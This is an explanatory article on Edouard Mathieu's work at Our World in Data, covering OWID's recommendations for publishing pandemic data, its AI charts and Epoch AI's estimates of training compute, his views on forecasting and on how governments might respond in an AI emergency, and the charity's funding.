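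The second was the 2023 paper by Blauer and colleagues in the journal *Eurosurveillance*. It grew out of a WHO meeting in May 2022 at which OWID, Johns Hopkins and Global.health presented their work. One co-author was Oliver Morgan of the WHO, who had also co-written the list of problems above. The group called on bodies such as the WHO to help set global standards for sharing data in an emergency, covering how often countries report, what they include, how finely they break the numbers down and how they describe them. They also wanted governments to work more closely with outside projects. Most of them ran such projects and so had a stake in the idea, but because Morgan co-wrote the paper, it is the closest thing to a WHO response to Mathieu's complaints.

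Herre and colleagues gave the most practical advice in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2024. Mathieu was the third of nine authors, all from OWID. They made seven recommendations to government agencies:

1. **Collect the relevant data.** Many countries did not publish test numbers early on, and most never published deaths by vaccination status. Chile did.
2. **Make the data comparable.** Agencies should use the same definitions over time and, ideally, across countries. Some counted people as vaccinated after one dose and others only after all the required doses.
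3. **Document the data clearly.** Malaysia's health ministry described every variable and how it had processed the numbers.
4. **Share data frequently and promptly.** In a fast-moving pandemic this means daily for the main figures, as Argentina and South Korea managed for vaccinations.
5. **Publish at a stable location.** The web address should stay the same, and new figures should not overwrite old ones.
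6. **Choose a reusable format.** A plain data file is best. Some agencies posted screenshots of spreadsheets.
7. **License others to reuse the data.** Many governments never said whether people could reuse their figures. OWID assumed that they could, and no government objected.

Most of this advice takes little effort to follow. Herre and colleagues report that agencies "often implemented" it when OWID gave it during the pandemic, and conclude that the agencies had not considered good practice before, rather than objecting to it. They give a few examples but don't say how many agencies made changes. The Pacific Community, a regional organisation, added booster data after OWID asked about them, and Austria and the Dominican Republic asked the team for advice.

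This is a more hopeful diagnosis than the one Mathieu gave in 2022, when he blamed the incentives to build dashboards. Both could be right about different agencies. Those that talked to OWID in 2021 wanted to appear in its charts, so they had a reason to cooperate that a health ministry reading a journal article in 2024 lacks.

Since then, there has been little sign that agencies have adopted the seven recommendations as a set. The ECDC now has an open data policy for its routine disease surveillance, but *EU/EEA routine surveillance open data policy* ties it to an EU directive on open data rather than to OWID's advice. The WHO has built an online "Collaboratory" where specialists develop analytical tools together. *Fostering cross-community collaboration to advance pandemic and epidemic intelligence* reports that participants discussed it at a WHO forum in March 2025. Shared tools may help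 in the next pandemic, but they don't require ministries to publish their data.

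## How the team came to publish AI charts

In an October 2022 interview on Hear This Idea, Mathieu named artificial intelligence as the problem he was stuck on. OWID had spent a few months discussing how to introduce the subject to readers who knew little or nothing about it. He thought the team could not start with AI safety (the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm) or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks), because neither would make sense to someone unsure what AI was.

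He compared explaining AI to running a train that had to stop at every station. Readers would first learn what AI is and what it was already doing to society. Only then would they reach the questions of whether it could match human abilities, what might happen if it did, and what researchers expected. He said people who know the subject well tend to skip the early stops because they forget what it was like never to have heard of AI.

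Mathieu named AI and pandemics as the two big topics he wanted OWID to cover next. After COVID-19, readers would understand why OWID was writing about pandemics, but AI would seem "pretty random" to people who knew the site for its work on poverty and climate change.

OWID also had little to put on a chart. It could count nuclear warheads, but many of the dangers people feared from AI had not happened. The best data came from Epoch AI, a research group that records the size of AI models and the amount of computation used to train them. OWID had already published several charts from Epoch AI's database. Mathieu valued the database's frequent updates, but thought a chart of FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs) would be "quite a terrible chart" to show a beginner, such as his parents. Simpler measures, like the number of papers at AI conferences,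 were of little use for judging what the technology could do.

He wanted something in between, perhaps a yearly competition with one combined score. Each model would take a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, then play several games and sit a school maths exam. He admitted that such a measure was almost impossible to build. It would also have become outdated quickly, since AI systems could solve complex maths problems within a little over two years. A more practical idea was a grid of 16 small charts, one per game, showing AI overtaking human players. Readers would see this without learning how chess ratings work.

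### The AI pages from 2022 to 2026

OWID's first collection on AI consisted of a topic page, five articles and 29 charts. Mathieu wrote in June 2023 that the team had published it in late 2022, a few weeks before the "craze" over ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the earliest article, a brief history of AI, is dated 6 December. Three of the others are now dated February or March 2023 on the topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*. Either the launch took longer than he remembered or OWID changed the dates when it revised the articles.

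Mathieu considered the timing the collection's biggest limitation. Still, it drew a six-figure number of page views and, to his relief, no negative reaction. Epoch AI's data reached a much wider audience, partly through *The Economist*, which reused them. Readers shared two articles most, both from the early stops on his imagined train: the brief history and one on how much technology can change within a lifetime.

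Max Roser explained why OWID took up AI in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (2022). He argued that if the public does not become informed and engaged, a few entrepreneurs and engineers will decide how AI changes the world. OWID's AI topic page still gives wider public engagement as its aim. This aim reflects a view about who should make decisions, and charts of computing power cannot show whether that view is right.

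On 21 September 2023, the team added 23 charts and a set of "key insights", which are short summaries of a topic's main points. Our World in Data credits the update to Charlie Giattino, Mathieu, Veronika Samborska and Roser. Mathieu had told the forum that policymakers liked these summaries because they could grasp the broad picture quickly and look at the details later.

Samborska alone wrote Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which appeared that January. Mathieu is one of four colleagues she thanks for comments. She argues that much of AI's recent improvement came from building larger systems rather than from scientific breakthroughs, and follows three quantities in Epoch AI's data:

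- **Training data** had doubled every nine to ten months since 2010.
- **Parameters**, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had doubled about every year.
- **Training compute**, the total number of operations that go into training, had doubled about every six months, compared with every two years between 1950 and 2010.

Her article also addresses the difficulty Mathieu had raised about FLOP. The largest model at the time had taken 50 billion petaFLOP to train (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations). Few readers can picture that, so she compares it with the 1.1 million petaFLOP that a high-end graphics card would complete in a year at full capacity. Training the model took about 45,000 times as much.

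By 2026 the charts also covered who uses AI and how much electricity it needs. The figures on use come from Microsoft. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that they are modelled estimates and not survey results. Microsoft observes visits to 19 AI tools, mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, and scales them up to cover phones and people whose devices it can't observe. One visit in the period counts the same as daily use. Where Microsoft has too little data for a country, it assigns the regional average, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values that can't be used to compare them.

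Microsoft also makes Copilot, one of the 19 tools, so the company that can see the figures on AI use has a commercial interest in it. Mathieu described a similar problem with energy data in 2022. The International Energy Agency (IEA) kept its figures behind a paywall, so OWID relied on the oil company BP. He called this "a very ridiculous situation", although as far as he knew BP's data were very good. OWID campaigned for the IEA to open its data.

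The electricity figures come from the IEA. Our World in Data's July 2026 newsletter, *Economic inequality, AI energy use, Hannah Ritchie’s book, and more*, put data centres' consumption in 2025 at around 485 terawatt-hours, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI-focused centres accounted for about a third of that. In the United States, all data centres together used 5% of the electricity, and in some states they used more than 20%, so the strain on local grids may matter more than the global total. Hannah Ritchie adds in the accompanying article that the effect on emissions depends on how clean those grids are.

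It is hard to tell from the credits how much of the AI work Mathieu did himself. Chart citations from November and December 2026 credit the topic page to Mathieu, Giattino, Samborska and Roser, in that order. An earlier citation in *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* has the same four names with Giattino first (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023).

### Inside one data page

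Many OWID charts have a data page that gives the definition, source, processing and date of update. The page for training compute, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, shows how much of an AI chart depends on decisions made outside OWID. The details below are from early December 2026.

Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models, going back to the 1950s, and the chart includes only those it considers notable. A model qualifies if it meets at least one of five criteria:

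- it improved on the state of the art
- other researchers cited it heavily
- it had over a million monthly users
- it was historically significant
- it cost more than a million dollars to train.

The chart is therefore a selection of prominent or expensive models, and its trend does not describe AI models in general.

Some developers publish the compute used to train their models. For other models, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and training data. If it can't, it may use the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's performance on standard tests. OWID uses one colour for "reported" models, where Epoch AI lists the developer's own figure among its methods, and another for "estimated" models, which are all the rest, including the few whose method Epoch AI has not yet recorded.

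Epoch AI gives an example of a hardware estimate it would trust: a laboratory states in a technical paper that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. To turn this into FLOP, suppose that each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and that the training run achieves 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Forty-five days is 3,888,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

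30,000 chips × 3,888,000 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The 40% is an assumption. The answer would be 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 30% and 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 50%. Epoch AI allows for such uncertainty with three confidence labels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table applies the labels to the same central estimate.

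| Label | Typical evidence | Error either way | Range for 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Technical details from a reliable source | 3 times | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Likely | A detailed leak, or an engineer's remark on a podcast | 10 times | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Speculative | Comparison with models of similar ability | 31 times | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

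The top of the speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. If compute doubles every six months, a threefold error equals about ten months of growth, and a 31-fold error about two and a half years. The chart covers more than seven decades, so errors of this size would not hide the long-term rise. But they often make it impossible to tell from the chart which of two recent models took more compute to train.

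The page gives 12 March 2025 as the last update, but 26 November 2026 as the day OWID retrieved the data. Samborska had promised monthly updates of the main AI figures, and the retrieval date suggests that the chart is much more current than the update date implies.

Epoch AI collects and checks the data on training compute, work that Mathieu's team did itself for COVID-19 tests and vaccinations. OWID takes the finished database and adds the charts, the two-colour classification and the explanations. Mathieu considered such explanations essential and told the forum that many OWID charts could mislead people without them.

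AI companies often don't publish figures, so Epoch AI estimates them. This is closer to Worldometer's use of best estimates than to OWID's copying of official figures, but Epoch AI labels how uncertain its estimates are.

### Forecasts and AI emergencies

Mathieu wrote that by June 2023 the team was "even more convinced" than at the launch that AI was one of the world's largest problems, but OWID had no plans to publish its own forecasts about AI or anything else. He thought forecasting would be risky and outside the team's expertise, since people came to OWID for a summary of existing knowledge, not guesses about the future.

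His colleagues were divided on how useful forecasting was. The sceptics mainly complained that forecasters often gave a probability without explaining it. Mathieu had made the same point to Hear This Idea the year before. He said people at effective altruism conferences kept asking why OWID did not show forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events. He thought readers would be baffled to see a chart of nuclear stockpiles followed by the odds of nuclear war according to strangers posting under usernames. OWID did show the United Nations' population projections, because readers knew the UN, and the team could explain what the numbers were based on.

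OWID was willing to report other people's expectations about the future but not to produce its own. One of its early AI articles reports when experts expect human-level AI, and the team worked with two forecasting groups, Metaculus and Good Judgment, on projects in which forecasters predicted how OWID's charts would continue.

Mathieu was less reserved about what governments should do. In the 2022 interview, he said the pandemic had made him more pessimistic about even larger catastrophes. He thought countries had eventually coordinated reasonably well, but had been extremely slow in January and February 2020. A much deadlier virus, or an AI system that rapidly became more capable, might leave days or hours to respond instead of months, and he spoke of a "most important week" in which the world would either act or fail to.

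Mathieu believed governments had plans for nuclear war but "no idea" what to do if somebody created an AGI that could quickly improve, including whether to shut it down or take over the company by law. He thought effective altruists had not discussed this enough either, despite all the time they spent on AI risk. He wanted countries to have the argument beforehand, because if a parliament needed several days to debate whether it could force a company to switch off a dangerous system, the delay might be fatal.

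Mathieu was unsure who should coordinate the response. A United Nations body would probably be too slow, while a private team of experts could analyse events quickly but would have no power. One of the hosts, Fin Moorhouse, suggested an agreement that would bring governments together once certain conditions were met. Mathieu found this more realistic and compared it to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, although the governments would still have to agree on something.

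The other host, Luca Righetti, objected that governments acting on early signs will sometimes respond to dangers that never arrive, and that the power to seize an AI laboratory or close borders could lead to authoritarian rule. Mathieu answered the first objection with the example of France, where in 2009 the health minister ordered tens of millions of doses of H1N1 flu vaccine for almost a billion euros. The flu season turned out nearly normal, and people mocked the minister for years. Mathieu thought the order had been sensible given what was known, and that it is better to react slightly too strongly than slightly too weakly.

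The example works for vaccines, where a false alarm mostly wastes money, but it is less convincing for seizing a company, which would be harder to undo and could set a precedent for later governments. Mathieu agreed that the problem was extremely difficult and saw this as another reason to debate it in advance. This is the strongest part of his case because it doesn't depend on which response governments choose. He made these remarks in 2022, before most of the current public debate about AI, and his views may have changed since.

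### Funders and editorial independence

In his 2023 reply about the Longview grant and OWID's article on longtermism, Mathieu also explained how OWID deals with donors. He wrote that its staff decided on and produced everything it published, and that they tried to persuade funders to give without conditions. Some grants did list deliverables, but only broad ones, such as "improving our content on democracy". Funders received a report about once a year, with links to work already online.

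If his account is right, donors can't edit OWID's charts. They could still have some influence over which subjects it covers, because a grant for work on democracy pays for charts on democracy rather than on another subject.

For AI, the charity's accounts partly support his position. Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026) lists two sources of restricted grants in 2025, meaning grants that funders tie to particular work. The Gates Foundation gave £1.47 million, with an emphasis on public health and development. The Wellcome Trust gave £0.47 million for work on mental health, infectious diseases and the effects of climate change. Neither grant was specifically for AI. Unrestricted donations and grants came to £2.49 million, almost twice the 2024 figure, and included £277,729 from 886 individuals.

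Our World in Data's *How we're funded* (2024, since updated) lists Gates, Wellcome, the Skip Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Mohn Westlake Foundation as current supporters. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also a major funder of work on risks from AI, so the question about Longview could equally apply to it. The accounts do not break down unrestricted money by donor, so outsiders cannot tell how much Coefficient Giving gave.

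The trustees list heavy reliance on a few donors among the charity's main risks. They also list AI, because nobody can predict how it will change online publishing and because AI tools increasingly draw on OWID's work, with no clarity on how they will credit it. The charity made unrestricted funding a priority in 2025 so that it could adapt.
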